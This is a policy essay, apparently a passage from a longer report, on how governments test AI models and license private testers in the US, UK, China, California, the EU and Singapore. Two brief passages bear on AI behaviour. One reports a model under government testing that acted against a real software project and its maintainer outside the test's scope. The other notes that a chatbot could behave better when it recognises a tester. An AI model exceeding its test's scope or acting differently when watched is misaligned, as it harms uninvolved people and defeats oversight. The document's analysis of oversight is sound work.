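If a model does badly, the institute can tell the developer, other agencies and ministers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This gives the institute influence but no legal powers. The European Union has given itself legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, while British politicians are still arguing over whether testing should be mandatory.

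### The American centre

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration renamed it again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after ordering officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

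It has strong technical staff for its size. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety. Its leadership, however, has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then.

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden years. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the web page section about these agreements later that month without explanation.

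The centre also tests foreign models, and its public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek won it support in Congress. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd praised the reports for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Publishing bad news about a foreign rival is politically easy. A public tester shows more independence when it publishes bad news about a domestic company that its government wants to promote or punish.

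### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. A draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop (2026), but Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement. The most detailed reading of the final version comes from the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The scheme has three steps:

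1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, gets 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting White House officials and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. These become "covered frontier models".
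3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and public release usually follows later. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* therefore warns that the delay before a model reaches the open market can exceed 30 days. The whole process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

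There is a good case for having the NSA do the testing. Its staff know which attacks work against real systems and which foreign groups are using them, and a private testing firm cannot buy that knowledge. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

But Ropes & Gray point out that because the threshold is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will exceed it, and the public can't comment on the criteria. Outsiders also can't tell whether the NSA has treated two competing companies alike. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not detect a model that gives dangerous medical advice, such as telling someone with severe asthma to book a routine appointment.

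Events soon cast doubt on how voluntary the scheme was. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling them for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group, saying the government had asked it to do so. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

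The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that no law established. The think tank is a determined critic of Trump, though it accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its best evidence is the GPT-5.6 episode, in which a company held back a product until it got permission. Still, two cases in one summer are too few to show a settled regime, and the legal force in the Anthropic case came from export law, which predates the order.

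Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The outcome depended on a struggle between officials, advisers and business leaders whom the president listened to. This matters for the design of a testing system because the United States briefly had a way to block frontier models, but its public tester did not control it.

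### How the results disappeared from view

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the centre was told to pause publication while agencies implemented the new order, amid concern about models that could assist cyber-attacks or the development of biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The centre was to continue testing and sharing its results within government.

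In his letter of 26 June, Budd asked Cairncross and a colleague to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd is a Republican who supported the NSA's new role, so his request wasn't simply a complaint from the opposition. The Associated Press reported that the pause was still in place five months after the order.

The administration also kept the rules of the voluntary scheme from the public. It finished them by its August deadline, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see them. They were still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained why the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

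The group narrowed its request to four kinds of document, including the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the accompanying index includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws and privileged internal discussions.

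Secrecy about the benchmark's questions is much easier to defend than secrecy about the trusted partners' names or the law that permits the scheme, because only publishing the questions would spoil the test. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly grants one political party early access to the best models before an election and refuses the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but people outside the scheme could not easily rule it out.

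Control of the centre was also moving. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by the news site The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

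Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money, and both could be true. A public tester may write a soft report to keep a job or a budget, just as a private tester may to keep a client. Back-checks and publication help in both cases, but a White House that controls the tester may also control the back-checks.

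### What legal form would protect a public tester?

The centre's duties are not set by law, so any administration can shrink, move or ignore it without asking Congress. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's current work into law, raise its funding to $20 million (a ceiling set by the House committee that controls spending) and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license independent verification organisations.

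Putting the centre's duties into law would make it harder to abolish. By itself this would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026, because an agency can have a secure existence and a gag. More specific rules would have helped:

| What happened | Rule that would have helped | How politicians could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated misconduct or incapacity | Courts may refuse to enforce the limit |
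| Officials stopped publication | A duty to publish a summary of each test by a set date, with secret details in an annex | Classifying too much |
| Officials asked staff to report informally to the White House | A statutory line of reporting and a public log of contacts about live tests | Conversations that nobody logs |
| The government restricted a model with little regard to the test | A duty on the deciding agency to explain publicly how it used the test | Writing the explanation after the decision |

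The duty to publish looks like the most valuable of these. If a report is due on 1 September and doesn't appear, journalists, legislators and judges will know without a leak. Protection against dismissal is weaker in the United States than it sounds, because the Supreme Court has, since 2025, let the president remove members of agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

The choice of parent department matters too. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a successful American product is dangerous. Some members of Congress have considered the departments of Energy, State or War instead. A security department would have better access to secrets but would probably be even less willing to publish. The Associated Press offers a more encouraging comparison, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency crashes cars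 into walls, sets safety standards and publishes its crash data, which car buyers can use without caring who runs the agency.

However, a tester with too much independence from ministers may have little influence, even if its reports are excellent. The British institute gets much of its influence from being close to the people in power. No statute protects it, and it has kept publishing because successive ministers have allowed it to. It is sensible to let politicians choose the institute's broad priorities and receive its advice, but to give them no say over what a particular test found or whether the result is made public.

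### A test that can stop a launch, and one that may lack access

China's interim rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, apply to services for the public. Services capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people, which in practice includes most chatbots, must complete a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they can lawfully launch.

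A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee (2024) requires the company, or a third party it hires, to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The last rule is a good one because without it, a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

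Officials then asked the model their own questions. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that local offices of the regulator were doing this in batches, and that one company failed without being told clearly why, adjusted its model by guesswork and passed months later. By March 2025 the regulator had listed 346 completed filings. A state can therefore run a compulsory check on hundreds of services if companies do most of the testing themselves.

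However, much of the Chinese test measures political obedience. The first category of risk in the technical document is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes challenges to the state and its system. Passing shows that a chatbot is acceptable to the government, but may be little evidence that it is safe for a patient. The same process could be used to check medical advice or to censor it. This gives a democracy considering its own approval test a strong reason to set the criteria in public and let companies appeal to a court.

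In November 2026 New York launched a testing centre at Binghamton University, part of the state's public university system. Unlike the federal centre, a university is outside the White House's chain of command, and its academics have a professional interest in publishing. But a university has no general power to make a company hand over an unreleased model or internal records, so unless a statute gives the Binghamton centre that power, it will have to negotiate for access as private testers do. An ordinary customer account would be enough to test many applications.

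### Who supervises the public tester?

A government body can cause harm when it tests AI systems. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model's cyber abilities when the model acted against a real software project and its maintainer, though neither was part of the test. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. No harm resulted, according to the institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

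Testers routinely switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do if someone removed them. This is much riskier when the system can reach the open internet, and it endangers people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer of a small software project, for example, would struggle to object to a test that the government has kept confidential.

The institute deserves credit for investigating and publishing, and Anthropic also published an assessment. But the institute had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so both accounts came from the organisations with the most to lose. If a private testing firm had caused the incident, few people would have been satisfied with reports from only the firm and its client.

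Ordinary government oversight doesn't fill this gap well. A parliamentary committee can call the institute's director to give evidence, and public auditors can examine its spending, but neither is set up to judge whether a particular test needed a live internet connection. Medical research offers a better example. An ethics committee reviews a trial on patients before it starts, and people outside the research team can stop it if something goes wrong. A similar panel for high-risk AI tests could ask why a simulated network wouldn't be enough, who will monitor the test, and who will notify any outsiders it affects. Its members would need security clearance, and it would have to be separate from both the institute and the developers.

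The same question is harder to answer for the NSA's classified testing. The British public knows about the July incident because the institute disclosed it. If a secret programme made a comparable mistake, even the people affected might never find out where the attack came from.

### Which tests should the government do?

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, deals more with designing tests than with running them. But they point out that the two are hard to separate, since the person interpreting a result may need to know how the test was built. They describe four routes: a public institute can develop a test alone, develop it with hired experts, fund outsiders to develop it, or leave it to the AI companies.

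Their criteria come in two groups. The first concerns the risk:

- How rare is the expertise?
- Does the work need classified information?
- How urgently does anyone need the test?
- Do the possible developers of the test have good reasons to want the harm prevented?

The second covers how much access to the model the method needs, what it costs, which technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that it works. Thurnherr and colleagues use these first to identify who can develop the test, and then to find who among them would be fast and effective, and independent enough for the size of the risk. A company with a conflict of interest can remain a candidate if a public body could detect a bad test.

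The memo assigns public institutes to test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the potential harm is enormous, the work may need classified information, and the testers need deep access to the model. Testing whether a model helps novices by explaining published biology takes scarce expertise but probably no secrets, so the memo recommends paying several outside groups to develop versions of that test, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop some that others can verify. It recommends the same for cyber misuse that testers can examine without access to a model's inner workings.

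This last result is hard to reconcile with Executive Order 14409, which classifies the entire benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. By the memo's criteria, the NSA should keep the parts that draw on intelligence, but outsiders could do much of the rest openly. The memo's conclusions are judgements rather than measurements, and it was not written with the models of 2026 in mind. Still, it makes a useful distinction between secret facts and a secret process, which the order does not make.

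Under these criteria, the government clearly has little reason to write and run the triage chatbot test with its own staff. Emergency doctors know more about the subject than any intelligence agency, the test needs no state secrets, an ordinary account gives enough access for a first round, and another team can repeat the vignettes. The public still has a strong interest in honest results, so the government has reasons to pay for the test, choose the tester or check the work.

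The American and British budgets are also too small to test every AI application. If a thorough test of one application cost $100,000, the American centre's entire yearly allocation would pay for 100 tests, with nothing left for frontier models. The British institute's larger budget would cover fewer than 900 a year. The $100,000 figure is invented, but it is not extravagant for work that includes real users. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices alone passed 1,000 entries in 2025, and many of those products change with every software update.

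More money would help, but skilled people are also scarce. Frontier developers can pay several times a civil servant's salary. Christiano's presence in Washington shows that some excellent researchers will accept lower pay for work they believe in, or for the chance to examine models from several competing companies. They are less likely to stay if a new director can be gone in four days and their reports go unread. According to Transformer, a firm legal basis should help with recruitment for this reason.

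Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its funding falls. The American centre kept its allocation in 2026, but the public still lost access to its results. Paying outside groups to run some of the same tests, under contracts that let them publish, would protect against both problems. The public institute would keep the work that requires secret information, and enough skilled staff to repeat a sample of the tests the outside groups report.

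## How would a regulator license private testers?

A government that cannot test every AI product itself can approve private organisations to do the work, and withdraw approval from those that do it badly. It then supervises perhaps a few dozen testers instead of thousands of products. California passed a law of this kind in September 2026, and the European Union has used a similar system for ordinary products for decades. Neither system follows the theory that inspired much recent American legislation.

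### Regulatory markets

The theory comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a division of labour with four steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
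3. Every company in the field has to hire a licensed organisation, but it can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government keeps measuring the outcomes, and suspends or revokes the licence of an organisation whose clients do badly.

Hadfield and Clark call these organisations private regulators because they would do more than test. A private regulator for self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles, look for risky behaviour and require software changes. Private regulators would also sell red-teaming services.

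Hadfield and Clark want a market mainly because AI rules contain very little technical detail. Canada's toy rules, by contrast, fail a doll if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable rule exists for a "fair" or "robust" chatbot. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to set itself objectives such as fairness and to document what it does about them, but doesn't set a level of fairness to reach. Hadfield and Clark doubt that standards committees will supply the missing numbers. They also doubt that civil servants will invent the necessary tools, even if governments could hire top engineers, so they want private investors to risk their money on competing methods.

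Private regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and convenience, because all of them must achieve the same outcomes to keep their licences. The market could also be international, without governments first having to agree on a common standard. To check a facial-recognition product, one private regulator might examine its training data, another might run statistics on its results, and a third might show test cases to a jury. A country that distrusted juries could refuse to license the third, and a company would pick a regulator licensed in the countries where it wanted to sell.

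The weak point is measuring outcomes. Car accidents are easy to count, but Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is red-teaming to stop frontier models from helping people make biological weapons, and nobody can count the attacks that a good red team prevented. In their example, a panel of experts would license red-teaming companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model would resist the best current attempts at misuse. This may be sensible, but the panel would be judging the testers' methods, and the government would need much of the expertise it was supposed to be short of to do that.

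Even outcomes that can be counted can be too rare for a regulator to judge testers by. In an invented example, two licensed testers each cover triage chatbots that handle 100,000 consultations a year. One tester's chatbots miss four emergencies with serious consequences, and the other's miss two. Equally good testers would often differ that much by chance. If each tester's chatbots handled a million consultations, and the counts were 40 and 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation, provided that someone had traced the patients to find out what happened to them. A regulator of such chatbots would probably need to repeat some of the testers' work rather than wait for the harm to show up in the statistics.

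### Competing to be lenient

The main objection to this arrangement is that companies will choose the tester who gives them the least trouble. A licence discourages testers from softening their reports, because a tester caught doing so can lose its whole business. But testers still have a reason to please their clients, who choose them and can still leave.

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators may help their clients cheat, and they discuss two cases in which governments relied on private checks and failed to supervise them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the regulator's oversight was inadequate before two 737 MAX aircraft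 crashed. Unlike Boeing, licensed outside testers would not be checking their own products, but the regulator would still need money and staff to supervise them.

Hadfield and Clark first propose a believable threat to revoke licences. If one tester has 80% of the market, a regulator can't easily shut it down, because most of the industry would have nobody to test its products. They therefore suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easy to switch testers. They also expect testers to report rivals who win business by being lenient. That may happen, though a tester whose own records are weak has a reason to keep quiet, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that testers might collude.

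Supervision should be easier in one respect, because a government might have five or ten private regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies, and could compare their findings. But that many regulators need a lot of clients. If only two or three companies make a type of AI, they can't support several competing testers. On this argument, licensing suits applications with many makers, such as triage chatbots, better than the frontier models in Hadfield and Clark's own example.

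A regulator could also guard against conflicts of interest among testers' staff and board members. Much of the necessary expertise is inside the AI companies, so testers will want to hire from them, and those hires may still own shares in their former employers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making such people sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off testers' boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

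The government could also pay testers in a way that rewards vigilance, but a bounty for each unsafe company they catch may fail. *Both eyes open* (2023) presents a mathematical model of a regulatory market in which AI companies and private regulators copy whichever strategies earn the most. Companies learn to behave well when regulators are looking hard, so regulators earn fewer bounties and stop investing in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. Like the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, this works only if somebody checks the tester's work.

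### California's designated testers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs) in several states. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

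The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. Universities and non-profits can apply as well as companies. An applicant will have to show its qualifications and explain the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. In setting its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant can:

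- assess the risks of an AI system and identify the measurements behind that assessment;
- employ or engage people with enough technical expertise;
- manage conflicts of interest;
- stay free of the assessed company's control when it reaches its conclusions.

The company under assessment may pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This bans the most obvious kind of bribe. However, the company still picks its IVO, and the law doesn't provide for the random assignment, central payment or back-checks used in Gujarat.

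The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These procedures must take into account failures to follow appropriate standards, serious misstatements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. These grounds are broad enough to cover a softened report. However, the law does not require the agency to inspect anyone's work, so the agency may not learn that a report was softened unless a whistleblower, a rival or an injured customer brings it evidence.

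Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise its standards and methods and describe changes in its governance, its funding or the information in its application. The IVO may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. The report need not say which systems the IVO assessed or what it found, so legislators could read every report without learning whether an IVO had ever given a client an unfavourable assessment.

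Anthropic has proposed more disclosure than this for developers of advanced models. Under a framework it released in June 2026, evaluators would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say where they disagreed with it. They would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including about how the developer treated them.

No company in California has to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. The law's main practical effect may be in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system has been audited against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill, in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against injury claims.

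A patient might sue because a triage chatbot told them to wait and their asthma nearly killed them. The software company could cite its audit as evidence that it had taken care. The patient's lawyers could reply that the auditor used only neat written cases and never observed a frightened person typing. This gives a company some reason to choose an auditor whose work will withstand cross-examination, rather than a lenient one. But an honest report that lists unfixed faults might help the patient, so a cautious company may prefer not to have one.

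### What the legislature removed

The bill was much more ambitious two months before Newsom signed it. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members were to include people from large and small AI businesses, an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, and the attorney general or a delegate.

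The commission would have written two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would have set out what a system had to do to satisfy existing state law, and an advanced safety standard would have recognised systems that went well beyond it. IVOs were to be the auditors capable of judging whether systems met the advanced standard.

Business groups criticized the plan. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to judge technical standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field. It also complained that the bill left the standards' legal force unclear. TechNet, a trade association, feared that each state would end up with its own version of best practice. The Chamber's concern about expertise was reasonable, though a commission with proper technical staff might have addressed this.

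The final law replaces the commission with working groups and drops both tiers of standards. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. The law does not reserve places for patients, workers or consumers, although the agency is to consult them "as appropriate".

These cuts removed the core of Hadfield and Clark's model, in which the government decides what a safe product must achieve, requires companies to hire a licensed organisation and polices the licences. California now only polices the licences. An IVO's designation will be evidence that the tester is competent, so it works more like accreditation. Each IVO will have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a good result.

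### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, at the same time. It covers a larger group than SB 813 (text reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

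An auditor registers by supplying its contact details, the laws it audits against, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of its procedures and the standards it uses. Registration does not test the auditor's competence. The state publishes the information on a website, with a notice that it does not endorse any auditor, and the public can report misconduct through the same site. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general.

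The stronger provisions concern how auditors behave:

- They can't audit work that they helped to design, build or run.
- A person who held a relevant job at the company within the past 12 months can't be assigned to its audit.
- Nobody can seek or negotiate a job with the company while auditing it.
- They must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years.
- They can't punish staff who report them to the authorities.

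The rule on jobs would forbid job talks like those Bak-Coleman found during one assessment of Anthropic, if that assessment counted as a covered audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final version lets them start negotiating the day the audit ends.

The auditor must describe the audit's limits in the report, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. That is one of the best rules in either law, but the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company that hired it, or require anyone to publish it.

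The definition of a covered audit leaves a large gap. A team that runs asthma cases through the triage chatbot is measuring the chatbot's behaviour, and probably isn't assessing the internal controls that the chatbot needs to comply with state law. One benefit is that university researchers won't have to register before they test a public chatbot. But the gap also means that the registry may govern checks of paperwork more closely than checks of behaviour.

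Under a special provision for licensed accountants, those who follow their profession's own rules count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and the content of reports. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The accountants' rules on independence are much more developed than anything AI testers have, but they were written for other work. An accounting firm that audits a medical chatbot will still have to bring in people with medical expertise, who know, for example, when asthma is an emergency.

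Fees could also keep small testers out. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover the full estimated cost and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A small non-profit with three good red-teamers could not pay that, though the big accounting firms easily could, so the legislature may have to subsidise the registry if it wants a varied market.

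California's earlier attempts to require independent audits of AI systems failed, which is the case for building this system before anyone has to use it. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several such bills, none of which had become law with the requirement intact. It quotes business groups that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and rules of conduct. A registry and a designation scheme partly address that complaint. According to MLex (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills, while BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was setting up a regime before the infrastructure for it existed. That objection is fair for mandatory audits but less persuasive against two laws meant to create the infrastructure, which give the state until 2028 and 2029 to do it.

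### Virginia, Ohio and Congress

Virginia considered IVOs before California acted. An earlier text from the Virginia General Assembly would have had the state's information technology agency license them, but legislators approved only a study. Fathom (2026) reports that the study measure passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, and that the governor signed it in April.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to study whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do and how much a framework would cost. If the commission favours a framework, it must also say whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The commission's deadline was 1 November 2026. Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that about two weeks earlier the study's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said Virginia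 would regulate AI in 2027. He spoke on the day the legislature's audit commission, a separate body, made its own recommendations on AI.

The most ambitious licensing plan is the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Under the act, the American testing centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Twice a year, every large frontier developer would have to retain an IVO to verify its compliance with the act and judge whether its safety framework was adequate. Developers would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted documents and staff.

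The centre would see the test results, refer possible violations to the attorney general and publish periodic summaries of the results. It could discipline or remove an IVO. This is far closer to Hadfield and Clark's model than California's law is, because developers would have to buy the service and the licensing body would learn what the testers found. But the White House could tell the centre to stop publishing, as it did in 2026, even while the centre was responsible for policing the IVOs.

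| Proposal | What it does about testers | Must anyone hire one? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Designates IVOs | No | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registers auditors and sets rules of conduct | No | Signed; registration required from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Studies a framework and possible licences | No | Signed; report due by 1 November 2026 |
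| Ohio HB 628 | Proposes an IVO scheme | Not settled | A bill in July 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Sets up a pilot programme | No general duty | Under way by September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Licenses IVOs | Yes, large frontier developers | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also require third-party audits of frontier developers. It would override state laws that place new obligations on developers over frontier risks, including laws on auditing. MLex reported on 10 September that the bill had not advanced. California's two laws might survive such a law better than Illinois's new audit requirement, because they place duties on auditors and the state agency rather than on developers.

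### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act builds on the system of notified bodies, which already check lifts, toys and medical devices. A testing organisation applies to an authority in its own country, listing the kinds of AI system it claims to be competent to assess and usually attaching an accreditation certificate. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the applicant has no certificate. After that, the body can issue certificates valid throughout the EU.

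A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't help design the product or sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It needs insurance and enough in-house expertise to evaluate any work it subcontracts. The national authority monitors the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate and demand action from the country that designated the body.

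The EU's supervision is more developed than California's, but for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and decisions about public benefits, the developer assesses its own system. The exception is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance. There the developer can assess its own system only if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. Otherwise it has to use a notified body.

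AI in a product that EU law already covers goes through that product's usual assessment procedure. The Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, which a developer can assess itself. But if the triage chatbot also counts as a medical device, as software that guides decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally does, medical device law will usually require a notified body to assess it. No such second law covers a tool that screens job applicants, so its developer can assess it even if it wrongly rejects thousands of people.

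The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the standards were late. Hadfield and Clark note that work on them began in May 2023 and that the EU expected to finish in 2026. They also doubt that the standards will contain much technical detail, because the Act requires companies to manage risks without specifying how much risk is acceptable. If a standard is vague, each notified body has to decide for itself what it requires, and a company can look for a body whose interpretation suits it.

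The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. PIP knew about inspections in advance and hid the evidence before they took place. EU medical device law now requires unannounced visits. AI testers could take a similar precaution by testing the live chatbot from ordinary accounts without telling the company when, because a developer that recognises a tester's account could show it a better-behaved model.

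### Private auditors for frontier models

The EU does not use notified bodies for general-purpose models. Its 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, asks developers of the most capable models to bring in qualified independent evaluators. A developer does not have to do this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched in good time and could not find anyone suitable. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can question what the developer did, and the Commission can appoint its own independent experts to evaluate a model.

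If developers can skip outside testing when no qualified evaluator is available, they have an incentive to keep the number of qualified evaluators low. A public list of approved evaluators would fix this, because a developer could no longer claim that nobody was available or reject a listed evaluator with unwelcome opinions as unqualified.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for checks on the largest developers, argues that private organisations should audit them under public oversight. It says that publishing more information is not enough, because some important details are legitimately secret and others make sense only to experts. An auditor can see the secret details and tell the public what they imply. Private organisations can hire and adapt faster than a government can, and public oversight is meant to keep them from becoming lenient.

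The proposal's most useful idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which shows how much an audit could have discovered. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest is continuous verification, designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

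A scale like this would also improve a licensing scheme for applications. A regulator could license one firm to run written cases through a triage chatbot and another to inspect the hospital's records and watch real patients, and require each to print its level on the first page of its report. Buyers could then see that the two firms' passes meant different things. But companies may buy the cheapest level that lets them advertise an audit, so someone still has to decide which level each kind of product needs.

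### Singapore's trial without licences

Singapore started with testing and left the question of licensing testers for later. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and its media and technology regulator ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI, including hospitals and banks, with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested the organisations' applications, not the underlying models. Testers gained no official status by taking part, and the organisations did not have to pass the tests.

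The lessons were mostly practical. Testers and deployers had to work out which risks mattered in each setting, and they often found that suitable test data did not exist. Testers who looked only at an application's final answer could miss the step where it had gone wrong. Using one language model to grade another saved time but needed careful human checking. A licensing authority would need to know this before it could write a sensible exam for testers. California's agency has to write its criteria by 2028 without running its own pilot, because the legislature dropped the clause that would have allowed one.

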